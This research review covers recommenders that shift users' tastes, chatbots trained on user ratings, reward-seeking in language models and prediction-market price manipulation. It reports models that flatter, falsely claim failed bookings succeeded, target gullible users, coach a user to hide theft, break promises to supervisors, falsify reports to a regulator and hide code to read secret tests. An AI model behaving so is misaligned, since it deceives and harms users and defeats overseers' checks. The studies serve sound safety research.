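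The researchers trained a program by Q-learning on five simulated users, and it learned this timing. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. It then showed them mainly right-wing articles in the second quarter and mainly left-wing ones in the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not try to polarize the centrist, whose interests it could not shift, and it used the same strategy on partisan users who were not in its training.

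Tampering may not have been needed for a high score. A simple alternative that recommended at random for the first third of the session, then recommended only the source that had received the most clicks, got a similar reward. Every training run still led to tampering. The comparison doesn't show how much tampering adds, though, because random recommendations also polarize some users by accident. The main limitation is that Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarizing effect into the simulation. Their result shows that a standard learning method can find and use such an effect, but real users may not respond this way.

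### Estimating the shift before deployment

A company could try to predict how a new recommender will change its users before releasing it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to do this using ordinary records of what the company has offered and what users have chosen. A model learns from these records to estimate each user's tastes and predict how those tastes will change. The designers then let the new recommender make offers to simulated users, adding each simulated choice to the record before the next offer.

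The designers have to assume how tastes lead to choices, since the records contain only the choices. Carroll and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 short sessions with artificial users, whose true tastes they knew. The estimates were almost as good as those calculated with the true rules, and remained fairly good when the assumption about choices was somewhat wrong.

In this simulation, a user's taste is a direction on a circle. Users' tastes started near 130 degrees, but users chose much more consistently if their tastes moved to around 270 degrees, which made them easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues compared training a recommender only on the user's next choice (short-horizon) with training it to maximize total engagement over the session (long-horizon). They also judged the recommended items by the tastes users had at the start and by the tastes they would have developed with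 a feed of random items.

| Training | Engagement under current tastes | Value under original tastes | Value under tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-horizon with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-horizon training increased engagement by 31%, but the recommended items had no value when judged by users' original tastes. This recommender would have looked like the best of the four if judged only by engagement. Short-horizon training also moved users toward the predictable region, though less strongly, so a short horizon does not guarantee that a recommender will leave users' tastes unchanged.

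In the rows with a penalty, Carroll and colleagues penalized departures from "safe shifts", meaning changes in taste that the designers are willing to trust. They used the two standards in the table as examples of safe shifts and gave them the same weight as engagement. The sum of the three scores for long-horizon training rose from 6.33 without the penalty to 16.05 with it. Part of this improvement is automatic, because the training was now maximizing that sum. Engagement fell by 30%, to below its level under ordinary short-horizon training.

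A company would have to train and test the recommender on the model's simulated users instead of real ones. When Carroll and colleagues did this, the penalty still raised the true total, from 3.36 to 15.52. The totals estimated with the model ranked the two recommenders correctly, but the estimate for the unpenalized one was 7.17, more than twice its true value.

### Changes that users welcome

A random feed is an odd standard for healthy change. Someone who comes to love jazz through a recommender may be glad of the change, even though a random feed would not have produced it. Ashton and Franklin (2022) make this objection directly to Carroll and colleagues in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. They argue that causal analysis cannot separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, because the difference depends on the user's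 meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. For example, one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, while someone else might enjoy a film and wish they didn't.

People also have preferences about how their tastes change, called meta-preferences. A reader may be happy to change her mind after studying a subject but object if a company changes it to get more clicks. Ashton and Franklin suggest asking users for consent first, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's contents. A recommender could also show users what it has inferred about them, so that someone who watched a few 1970s musicals could say whether she wanted more. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender might then learn to manipulate the meta-preferences instead.

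Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that penalizing every departure from a user's original tastes would reward a system for keeping people as they are, and that any list of safe shifts will omit some harmless ones. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a similar problem with rewarding a recommender according to a fixed model of the user's interests. The recommender would have no incentive to change her interests, but if she became interested in politics on her own, it would keep filling her feed as if she weren't.

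Exposure can also teach people what they already like. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a consumer who discovers her tastes by trying goods that a provider chooses. She learns most when the provider offers one good at a time. If he always offers the same goods together, she can't tell which of them she enjoyed, and he may be able to sustain a mistaken belief about her tastes. An observer who saw only that her choices had changed would not know whether she had learned something or been misled.

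### What happens when researchers alter real feeds

All three simulations assume that recommendations change what people want or believe. Researchers can test this assumption on real users without a platform's help, either with a browser extension that reorders the posts they see or by paying them to change their settings.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes an experiment with 1,256 American users of X. A language model identified posts in their feeds that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms. For a week, an extension moved these posts down the feed for some people and added more of them for others. People who saw fewer of them rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than a control group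 did, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The changes also affected people's anger and sadness while they scrolled, but the researchers detected no such difference in a survey the day after the experiment ended. They found no significant effect on how much people used or engaged with the site.

A longer experiment found a similar effect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative ranking algorithms on 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on desktop computers, for six months around the 2024 US election. Some algorithms promoted constructive posts or posts likely to appeal to both parties, and one added news from varied sources. On average, the algorithms narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other by 1.5 degrees. Hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations on a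 broader index, enough to move a typical person only from the 50th percentile to the 49th. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence, and users reported slightly worse experiences.

The result on hostility only just met the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it was one of ten main outcomes. Ten independent tests of an intervention with no effect would produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time. The agreement with Piccardi and colleagues' result makes chance a less likely explanation.

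These experiments used rankings designed by researchers, but Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 US users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, roughly from the 50th percentile to the 55th. It did not measurably change party loyalty or hostility between the parties.

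Switching to the algorithm also made people more likely to follow conservative accounts. By the end, 11.7% of those who had switched followed one, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. People who switched from the algorithm to the chronological feed showed no comparable change in views or in the accounts they followed. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people keep following accounts the algorithm has shown them, so its influence continues after they turn it off. This could explain why an earlier study with Meta found no political effect from replacing the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram. But only 24% of participants in the Gauthier study had been using the chronological feed, mostly by choice, and they may have differed from the others in ways that affected the result.

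Field results support the assumption that feeds can change people, but the effects are much smaller than in the simulations. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a user's chance of clicking could rise from 40% to 75% within 30 recommendations. Real feeds took weeks or months to move average attitudes by at most about a tenth of a standard deviation. Kasirzadeh and Evans also assumed that articles from the opposing side polarize people, and the evidence for this is mixed. Piccardi and colleagues cite field experiments that found effects in both directions, and Stray and colleagues cite one in which subscribing to news from the other side slightly reduced hostility.

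The evidence on other outcomes is less settled. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) reports that findings often conflict on whether recommenders narrow the range of what people consume. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found, in a controlled experiment outside any real platform, that personalized rankings that rewarded engagement made audiences more polarized.

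### What outsiders cannot test

None of the experiments on X, Facebook and Reddit shows that a recommender has learned to change people in order to earn more reward. X's algorithm showed people posts with nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. A short-sighted program that promoted popular posts might have influenced people's views and habits in the same way. To prove tampering as Kasirzadeh and Evans define it, researchers would have to compare the recommender with the one that the same training would have produced if users' interests could not change. Outsiders can't retrain a company's system, and they usually don't know exactly what reward it maximizes.

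One result from Stray and colleagues is weak evidence that X's algorithm was not highly skilled at manipulating users. Their rankings reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Reddit, as one would expect if the companies had already tuned their feeds to hold attention, but increased the average time on X by 0.32 minutes a day. If X was trying to maximize time on its desktop site, outsiders had found a better way to do it, though X may have had another goal.

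Outside researchers also see only part of each system. Piccardi and colleagues had no access to X's full stock of posts, so they had to take hostile posts from other participants' feeds. Stray and colleagues could not alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, or observe how people who write posts would respond if everyone's feed changed. Gauthier and colleagues relied mainly on participants to report whether they had kept to their assigned setting, and they note that a platform can change its algorithm during a study without telling anyone.

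Even a platform experiment that tracks the recommender's response can be hard to interpret. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomized trial on a short-video platform, where a temporary campaign for a social cause changed what people watched. The recommender learned from this behaviour and changed its mix of videos, and engagement remained higher after the campaign ended. This is a feedback loop between users and a recommender, but the campaign may have created new tastes or revealed ones the recommender had missed, and both would leave similar click records.

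Companies can run more informative tests. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) explains that Netflix periodically keeps a small fraction of its members on an older version of its recommender to measure long-term progress. The recommender maximizes signals such as plays and thumbs-up ratings, which are proxies for whether members will keep subscribing. Comparing these members with the rest shows how much all the changes since the older version have affected viewing. But viewing could rise because the new version predicts people's tastes better or because it has altered them. To tell which, a company could train otherwise identical recommenders with short and long horizons, assign users to them at random, and later offer both groups the same random selection of items. A difference in what the groups chose would show that the training horizon had affected their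 tastes. The company would still have to ask users whether they welcomed the change.

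## Chatbots trained on users' approval

A chatbot writes its own replies, whereas a news feed chooses among posts that people have written. If a company trains a chatbot on users' ratings, it can learn whatever wording gets a thumbs-up, including wording that is false or harms the user.

Training a chatbot on users' approval could have three results. Suppose a user says she wants to leave her job and sell candles. The chatbot may flatter her by calling the plan brilliant, because people like praise. It may persuade her to resign that afternoon, because people who have just made a bold decision are in the mood to rate everything highly. This influence makes her easier to please, and it resembles the user tampering that Kasirzadeh and Evans found in simulated feeds, though it is short-lived. Or the chatbot may predict what its grader (the person or program that scores its replies) will reward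 and write that, which researchers call reward-seeking.

A chatbot can learn to flatter and influence users even if it has no representation of its reward, because training reinforces whatever scored well. A company can discourage both behaviors by scoring replies differently. A chatbot that sought reward would also respond to the new scores, but perhaps only where it expected someone to apply them.

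### How a thumbs-up enters training

A company first trains a language model on a lot of text and then on examples of good replies. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, the company scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the score combines several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The weight the company gives each signal shapes how the model behaves.

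Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 for quality and has a 60% chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and has a 90% chance. If the reward gives the thumbs-up 30% of the weight and quality the rest, the frank reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.69. The two tie at 40%, and at 50% the flattering reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70. A modest increase in the weight on the thumbs-up can therefore turn a frank model into a flattering one.

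Companies have good reasons to use users' ratings. Users provide them free, satisfied users come back, and the ratings can help a model adapt to each person. But the older training methods need someone to compare two replies to the same prompt, and a user usually rates only one. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a newer method, needs only single ratings. It makes approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely.

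### Simulated users with a weakness

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used KTO to train chatbots on simulated users' ratings in four settings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*).

| Setting | Simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants approval for drinking, gambling, theft or another harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
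| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool fails | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Most of the experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Another language model wrote about 128,000 opening situations, and other models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on both groups and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

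Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a gambling problem, was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and explained how to keep colleagues from noticing. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, also learned harmful behaviour.

The results for therapy and politics are extreme cases of flattery, since those users already wanted agreement. The advice setting shows influence, since the chatbot made undecided users more likely to go ahead, and those who did tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. In the booking setting, the chatbot got approval by giving a false report that the user could not check. This resembles settlement manipulation, because the user's verdict improved although nobody had booked anything.

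### Finding the users who are easy to influence

Few real people would approve of a therapist encouraging theft, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, only some of whom were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when only 2% were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and behave properly with nearly everyone else. It identified the gameable users from notes on each user's character, such as a note that the user was easily convinced by a therapist.

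Training leads a chatbot to target gameable users because encouraging only them earns higher ratings than encouraging everyone. Suppose encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by 4 points and lowers anyone else's by 4. If 2% of users are gameable, encouraging everyone lowers the average rating by 3.84 points. Encouragement raises the expected rating only when the user is more likely than not to be gameable, so the chatbot needs a clue that is more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among others.

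The chatbot can also learn from a clue unrelated to gullibility. In one version, half the users were gameable, and only their favourite colour set them apart. The chatbot learned to encourage people who liked red, and did so faster than it had with the notes on character. When the opening messages contained no clue, it had to judge from the conversation and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

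Targeting makes the problem hard to detect. If 2% of users are gameable, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no conversation with a gameable user. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original model.

### Filtering and safety training

The researchers mixed ordinary safety examples into the training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only a little. But the chatbot's scores on the standard tests improved, so a company relying on those tests might have concluded that it had solved the problem.

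They also used a second language model to find and remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to discourage users from booking, for example by questioning whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often missed this. In the therapy and politics settings, it caught most of the obvious harm, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

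When Williams and colleagues had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Sometimes the reasoning also showed that it was willing to deceive the user for her supposed benefit. The researchers drew no firm conclusion about intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. The experiment is therefore evidence of flattery, influence and deception, but not of reward-seeking.

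### What simulated users cannot establish

Simulations can show that training will exploit a weakness in users, but not how many real people have that weakness or how they would rate a harmful reply. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some details were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that consistently failed and harmful choices that led to happier users. In most settings the same small model played both the chatbot and the user, so the chatbot may have learned to give replies that the model rated highly but people would not.

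The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so they left out what happens after a user is deceived. A real customer would find out at the airport that she had no ticket, and might never use the chatbot again. Short conversations also can't show a lasting change in what someone wants, and the researchers called the behaviour "feedback gaming" partly to distinguish it from such changes. When they tried conversations of up to ten exchanges, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They expect better training methods to make manipulation over long conversations more effective, but this experiment does not show that.

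Some evidence comes from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead the people who checked their answers to factual and coding questions. Those people were outside evaluators, not users. A model usually has no information about the evaluator who will score it, so it can't tailor its replies to that person's weaknesses.

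### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million users a week. The new version flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on Friday the 25th and changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

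The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and brought in newer data. Each change looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the user ratings probably made the shift larger.

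Before the release, the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and decided to trust the users. The user trial measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and how much people used the model. Since thumbs-up ratings were also a training signal, a model that had become too good at earning them would do well in the trial.

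Afterwards, OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, could now block a release even if user trials went well. It added tests for flattery, said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional early trial for some updates. It also promised to announce even small updates and their known limitations.

An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when a user later regrets following bad advice. But in the simulated recommenders, rewarding engagement over a longer period also increased the incentive to change what users wanted, so a chatbot trained for long-term satisfaction can learn to influence users' preferences instead of flattering them.

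The episode is strong evidence that a widely used chatbot can become more flattering after a company starts rewarding approval. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs-up signal was responsible, because OpenAI changed several things at once and describes no test that removed only that signal. OpenAI's account also doesn't show that the model made users easier to please or that it was pursuing reward.

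### Testing whether a model follows its grader

A reward-seeking model behaves the same way as a model whose goal is to help whenever the grader rewards helpful replies. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed models' beliefs about the grader.

Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded programs with double quotation marks, while users preferred single ones. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy uses double marks more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'. The documents described only what people and graders prefer, never how AI models behave, so the model had no example to imitate.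 The researchers did not state the preferences in the prompt, which would have been easier, because a capable model might have recognized that it was being tested.

The researchers checked the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right target for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly showed the model trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader. The change in the method's result over a training run is therefore better evidence than the result at any one point.

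They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of reinforcement learning for capability, without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law, though the increase was uncertain on some sets. The models' choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, which suggests that the models had not simply become better at absorbing the documents.

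In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. In the documents, the grader's wishes conflicted with those of OpenAI's leadership.

| Belief about the grader | Early version breaks promise | Late version breaks promise |
|---|---|---|
| It rewards finishing the task, while leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| It rewards honesty, while leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

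Beliefs about the grader changed the early version's behaviour by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. The late version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it read the documents, so the change came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

This is the most direct evidence of reward-seeking among the studies here. It applies to unfinished versions of one model on particular tasks, not to the o3 that customers used. The grader in the documents was also an automatic code checker, and the models favored it over users. A chatbot that sought thumbs-up ratings would instead favor whatever users approve of in the moment, which the experiment did not test.

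The result may not hold for every model. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training may have been too limited to produce it, or the documents may have affected Olmo less.

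### Signs of reward-seeking in newer models

Højmark and colleagues also collected evidence from developers' 2026 reports on their models. Early training versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated in their written reasoning about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers to match. Monitoring of the model's internal activity showed signs that it was tracking a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

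Anthropic suppressed the internal pattern associated with graders in Claude Fable 5. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, which is good evidence that the pattern helped produce the behaviour. When the evaluation group METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its trial submissions to uncover the contents of secret tests. The hidden code was clearly aimed at the scoring, but a model can learn a particular way of cheating without any general tendency to seek reward.

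Written reasoning alone is a poor measure of that tendency. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late versions of o3 both mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but the late version's behaviour depended far more on what it believed about the grader.

### When training favours reward-seeking

Training can make a habit more common even if nobody meant to reward it. Suppose half of a model's replies open with praise, and the grader checks only whether the answer is correct. By coincidence, 60% of the replies with praise are correct, but only 40% of the others are. If the next version imitates only the correct replies, 60% of its replies will open with praise. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, described this process with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes a trait's average. The equation's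 estimates closely matched the changes they observed in language models.

How fast a habit spreads depends on how common it is at the start and how much reward it brings. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an approximate formula for one common training method:

dL/dt ≈ 2κηgπ(1 − π).

Here π is the share of replies that show the habit, L is its log-odds, ln(π/(1 − π)), and g is the habit's advantage in reward, measured in standard deviations. The constant κη depends on how the model is trained. A rare habit spreads slowly at first because few of the replies sampled in training show it. With the same advantage, a habit that starts in 1% of replies takes about eight times as long to reach 50% as one that starts in 10%.

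Reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader wants, may begin as a rare habit, but it is useful in many kinds of task. Suppose a company runs 1,000 rounds of training, divided equally among 100 kinds of task. Training can reinforce reward-seeking in all 1,000 rounds, but it reinforces a trick that works on only one kind of task in just 10. If the company trained on only that kind of task, every round would reinforce the trick too, and it would probably prevail over reward-seeking if it was more common at the start.

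*Physics of RL* found this pattern in a toy model, where enough variety in training let reward-seeking dominate even when it was very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), co-written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures spread a trait, and tests it on several training systems. It likewise predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking. This prediction does not show that any particular chatbot seeks reward. Users' ratings cover almost every subject, so by the same argument they could favour a general strategy of pleasing whoever gives the rating.

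Reward-seeking learned on some tasks may not affect everything a model does. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment from August 2026 in which researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. It often cheated on graded tasks, but otherwise refused harmful requests as the ordinary version did. However, when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible, they could get it to do things it had refused.

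Developers can also reward good habits directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning on realistic situations calling for beneficial traits improved results on dozens of tests, including some in areas the training did not cover. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the security company Gray Swan measured a cheating rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, while several competitors had rates above 10%. A reward-seeker might also score well if it expected a grader to penalize cheating, so developers would still need to change a model's beliefs about the grader to find out why it behaved honestly.

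## Pushing the price: how long a false signal lasts

A candidate's supporter may knowingly overpay for contracts on her to make her look more likely to win. The supporter hopes that journalists will report the higher odds, donors will give more, and voters will stop thinking a vote for her is wasted. For this to work, the false price must last long enough for people to notice it and change what they do. Researchers have studied for decades how long false prices last, but they know much less about how the public responds.

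### Why theory expected pushes to fail

Anyone who knows that a price is false can make money by correcting it. Suppose a candidate has a 50% chance of winning, and the market uses Hanson's logarithmic rule with b = $1,000. A supporter who pushes the price from 50 to 60 cents loses $20.41 on average, and whoever pushes it back gains the same amount. If the supporter pushes it from 50 to 70 cents instead, the average loss and the average gain both rise to $87.18.

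Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, argued that manipulators can even make prices more accurate. They took a standard model of informed trading and added a manipulator who wants the price near some target. If the other traders know the target on average but not exactly, they allow for the average push, which then has no effect on prices. Their remaining uncertainty about the target makes informed trading more profitable, which can improve accuracy. Hanson's blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* compares manipulators to noise traders, whose trades have nothing to do with the value of what they buy.

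The argument holds only if other traders expect manipulation and have enough knowledge and money to correct the price. If nobody knows much about a local election, or if those who do can't afford to trade, a false price may last.

### Manipulators in the laboratory

*Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) summarizes a 2006 experiment on price manipulation by Hanson, Oprea and Porter. Traders bought and sold an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half of them knew one amount it would not pay, and the other half knew the other, so together they had enough information to work out the payout. In some sessions, certain traders received a bonus that rose with the median price, which gave them a reason to push it up. The other traders knew the direction of this bias and allowed for it, and the manipulation failed.

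In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added observers who forecast the asset's value from its price. The asset was worth either 0 or 100, and each trader received a hint that was right two times out of three. Some traders earned a bonus if observers guessed a particular value. These traders tried to push the price towards that value, but Deck and colleagues report that the observers' forecasts were no less accurate.

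The manipulators in both experiments still bore their own trading losses. Deck and colleagues removed this restraint by paying manipulators only according to how much observers staked on the wrong value. In 16 of 20 rounds, one manipulator, who had a third of all the money and knew the asset's value, traded alongside eight ordinary traders.

Without manipulators, the correlation between average prices and the best forecast based on all the hints was 0.69, or 0.59 when traders had extra cash. In the session with manipulators, it was 0.02. Experienced observers did no better than chance, and novices tended to back the wrong value. Manipulators made a trading profit in almost 70% of their rounds, perhaps because they knew the answer, so trading losses would often not have deterred them.

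Deck and colleagues designed the experiment to favor the manipulators and ran only one session of each kind, so an unusually weak group of traders could have affected the result. The experiment is good evidence that a rich and determined manipulator can sometimes succeed, but not that this is common. Manipulators took part in 57% of trades but posted only 22% of the bids and offers, and the balance between outstanding bids and offers still helped to predict the asset's value. The observers who earned the most watched this balance.

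People who use prices to make decisions can also distrust them too much. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* reports an experiment in which managers relied too little on prices when manipulators were in the market. Suspicion of manipulation led to worse decisions even when nobody was manipulating the price.

### Attempts in election markets

Partisans have bet on elections for more than a century. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) studies the New York betting markets of 1880 to 1944, where party officials bet openly. In 1916, wagers reached $158 million in 2000 dollars, more than twice what the campaigns spent.

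Rhode and Strumpf found 19 newspaper charges of deliberate manipulation and compared prices before and after each alleged attempt. In presidential races, alleged Democratic manipulation coincided with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the Democrat's price, most of which disappeared on the second day. With races for governor and mayor included, the price was still above its earlier range five days after the alleged manipulation. Rhode and Strumpf could not tell whether the charges were true or whether real news had moved the prices.

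Better data are available for two sudden falls in George W. Bush's price on the betting site TradeSports in 2004. On 13 September the price fell 13 points, and it took about 45 minutes for the remaining effect to become too small to distinguish from ordinary movement. On 15 October a single trader's sales pushed the price from 54 to 10 in three minutes, but the effect became that small within three minutes after the sales ended. Commentators accused the sellers of trying to help John Kerry, but the trading records do not show why they sold.

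One of the researchers also made 11 planned trades on the Iowa market in 2000, using a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose the candidate at random. The trades totalled $3,116, about 2% of all trading in that year's presidential markets. They took place late in the evening, when few traders were watching, so that the price changes would be more likely to last. On average, the price rose by 4% of its value within half an hour, lost half of this gain within two hours and returned to its starting level within 12 hours.

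Iowa had one market on who would win the most votes and another on each candidate's share of the vote. Real news about the campaign should move prices in both. When the researcher traded in only one, the price in the other barely moved, so traders apparently did not mistake the purchase for news. The effect on prices lasted about a day when the researcher traded in both markets, as someone with inside information might.

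### 817 markets pushed at random

These results suggested that false prices disappear within hours or days, but 11 trades are too few to detect small lasting effects. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a much larger experiment on the prediction site Manifold between December 2023 and May 2024. They randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups, then bought enough contracts to raise the price by 5 percentage points in the first group, lowered it by 5 points in the second, and left the third alone. Each market had at least ten traders and would cost no more than $2 to push, at Manifold's rate for converting its currency into charitable donations.

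The pushes opened a gap of 10 points between the raised and lowered markets. The gap narrowed to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. By then, prices were therefore still on average nearly 3 points from where they would otherwise have been.

Prices recovered faster in some markets than in others. The table gives the share of the gap that had closed after a week.

| Feature of the market | With the feature | Without it |
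|---|---|---|
| Same question on Metaculus, another forecasting site | 47% | 23% |
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| More traders than usual | 33% | 17% |
| More comments than usual | 31% | 16% |
| More total trading than usual | 31% | 19% |

Only the difference for recent trading was statistically significant. The researchers could not assign these features at random, so a feature may not have caused the faster recovery. The pushes had a detectable effect in every group, including the quarter of markets with the most traders.

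The lack of cash winnings was probably not the main reason traders did not fully correct the false prices in the first experiment. To test this, Rasooly and Rozzi pushed prices in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, this time by 4 points and at an average cost of $15.72. Prices again returned only part of the way over six days. Among markets with recent trading, 43% of the gap closed, compared with 51% in the first experiment.

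The two sets of results are compatible. Rhode and Strumpf studied prominent races for president, governor and mayor, whose markets drew many traders, while most of the Manifold markets were small and had no outside forecast to check the price against. Many election markets on Kalshi and Polymarket are small too, so a false price may last longer in them than in the presidential market.

### Why prices return only part of the way

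In Hanson and Oprea's model, some traders are better informed than others. Rasooly and Rozzi instead modelled traders who simply disagree, each with a fixed belief about the event, limited money and a dislike of risk.

The traders deal with an automated market maker, as they do on Manifold. It holds y YES contracts, which pay if the event happens, and n NO contracts, which pay if it does not. The price of a YES contract is n/(n + y). When someone spends x on YES contracts, the market maker adds x contracts of each kind to its stock, then gives the buyer enough YES contracts to return the product y × n to its previous value. If it starts with 1,000 of each, the price is 50 cents, and raising it to 55 cents costs about 105 units of currency.

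After someone pushes the price up, every other trader has a reason to trade in the opposite direction. Those who still think the event is more likely than the price implies hold fewer contracts on it, because the contracts now cost more. The others buy more contracts against it. But a cautious trader stops before the price reaches her own estimate, because each additional contract adds risk and offers less expected profit. The recovery therefore slows as the price falls, and it can stop before the price returns to its earlier level.

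In the basic simulation, 11 traders have 100 units each and beliefs spread evenly from 0% to 100%. After the manipulator pushes the price from 50 to 55 cents, it falls only about 40% of the way back. The manipulator has spent more than any one trader owns, and no trader has both the money and the confidence to undo the whole push. With more traders, the price recovers faster and further. The price is also harder to move when everyone agrees the chance is 50%.

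Traders may also treat the price as evidence. Suppose a trader believes the chance is 40%, sees a price of 55 cents, and gives the price a weight of 20%. Her new estimate is

0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 40% = 43%.

A trader who gives weight to the false price has less reason to bet against it. If all traders gave the price full weight, it would not recover. An independent forecast, such as one on Metaculus, should weaken this effect, which fits the faster recovery of markets that had one.

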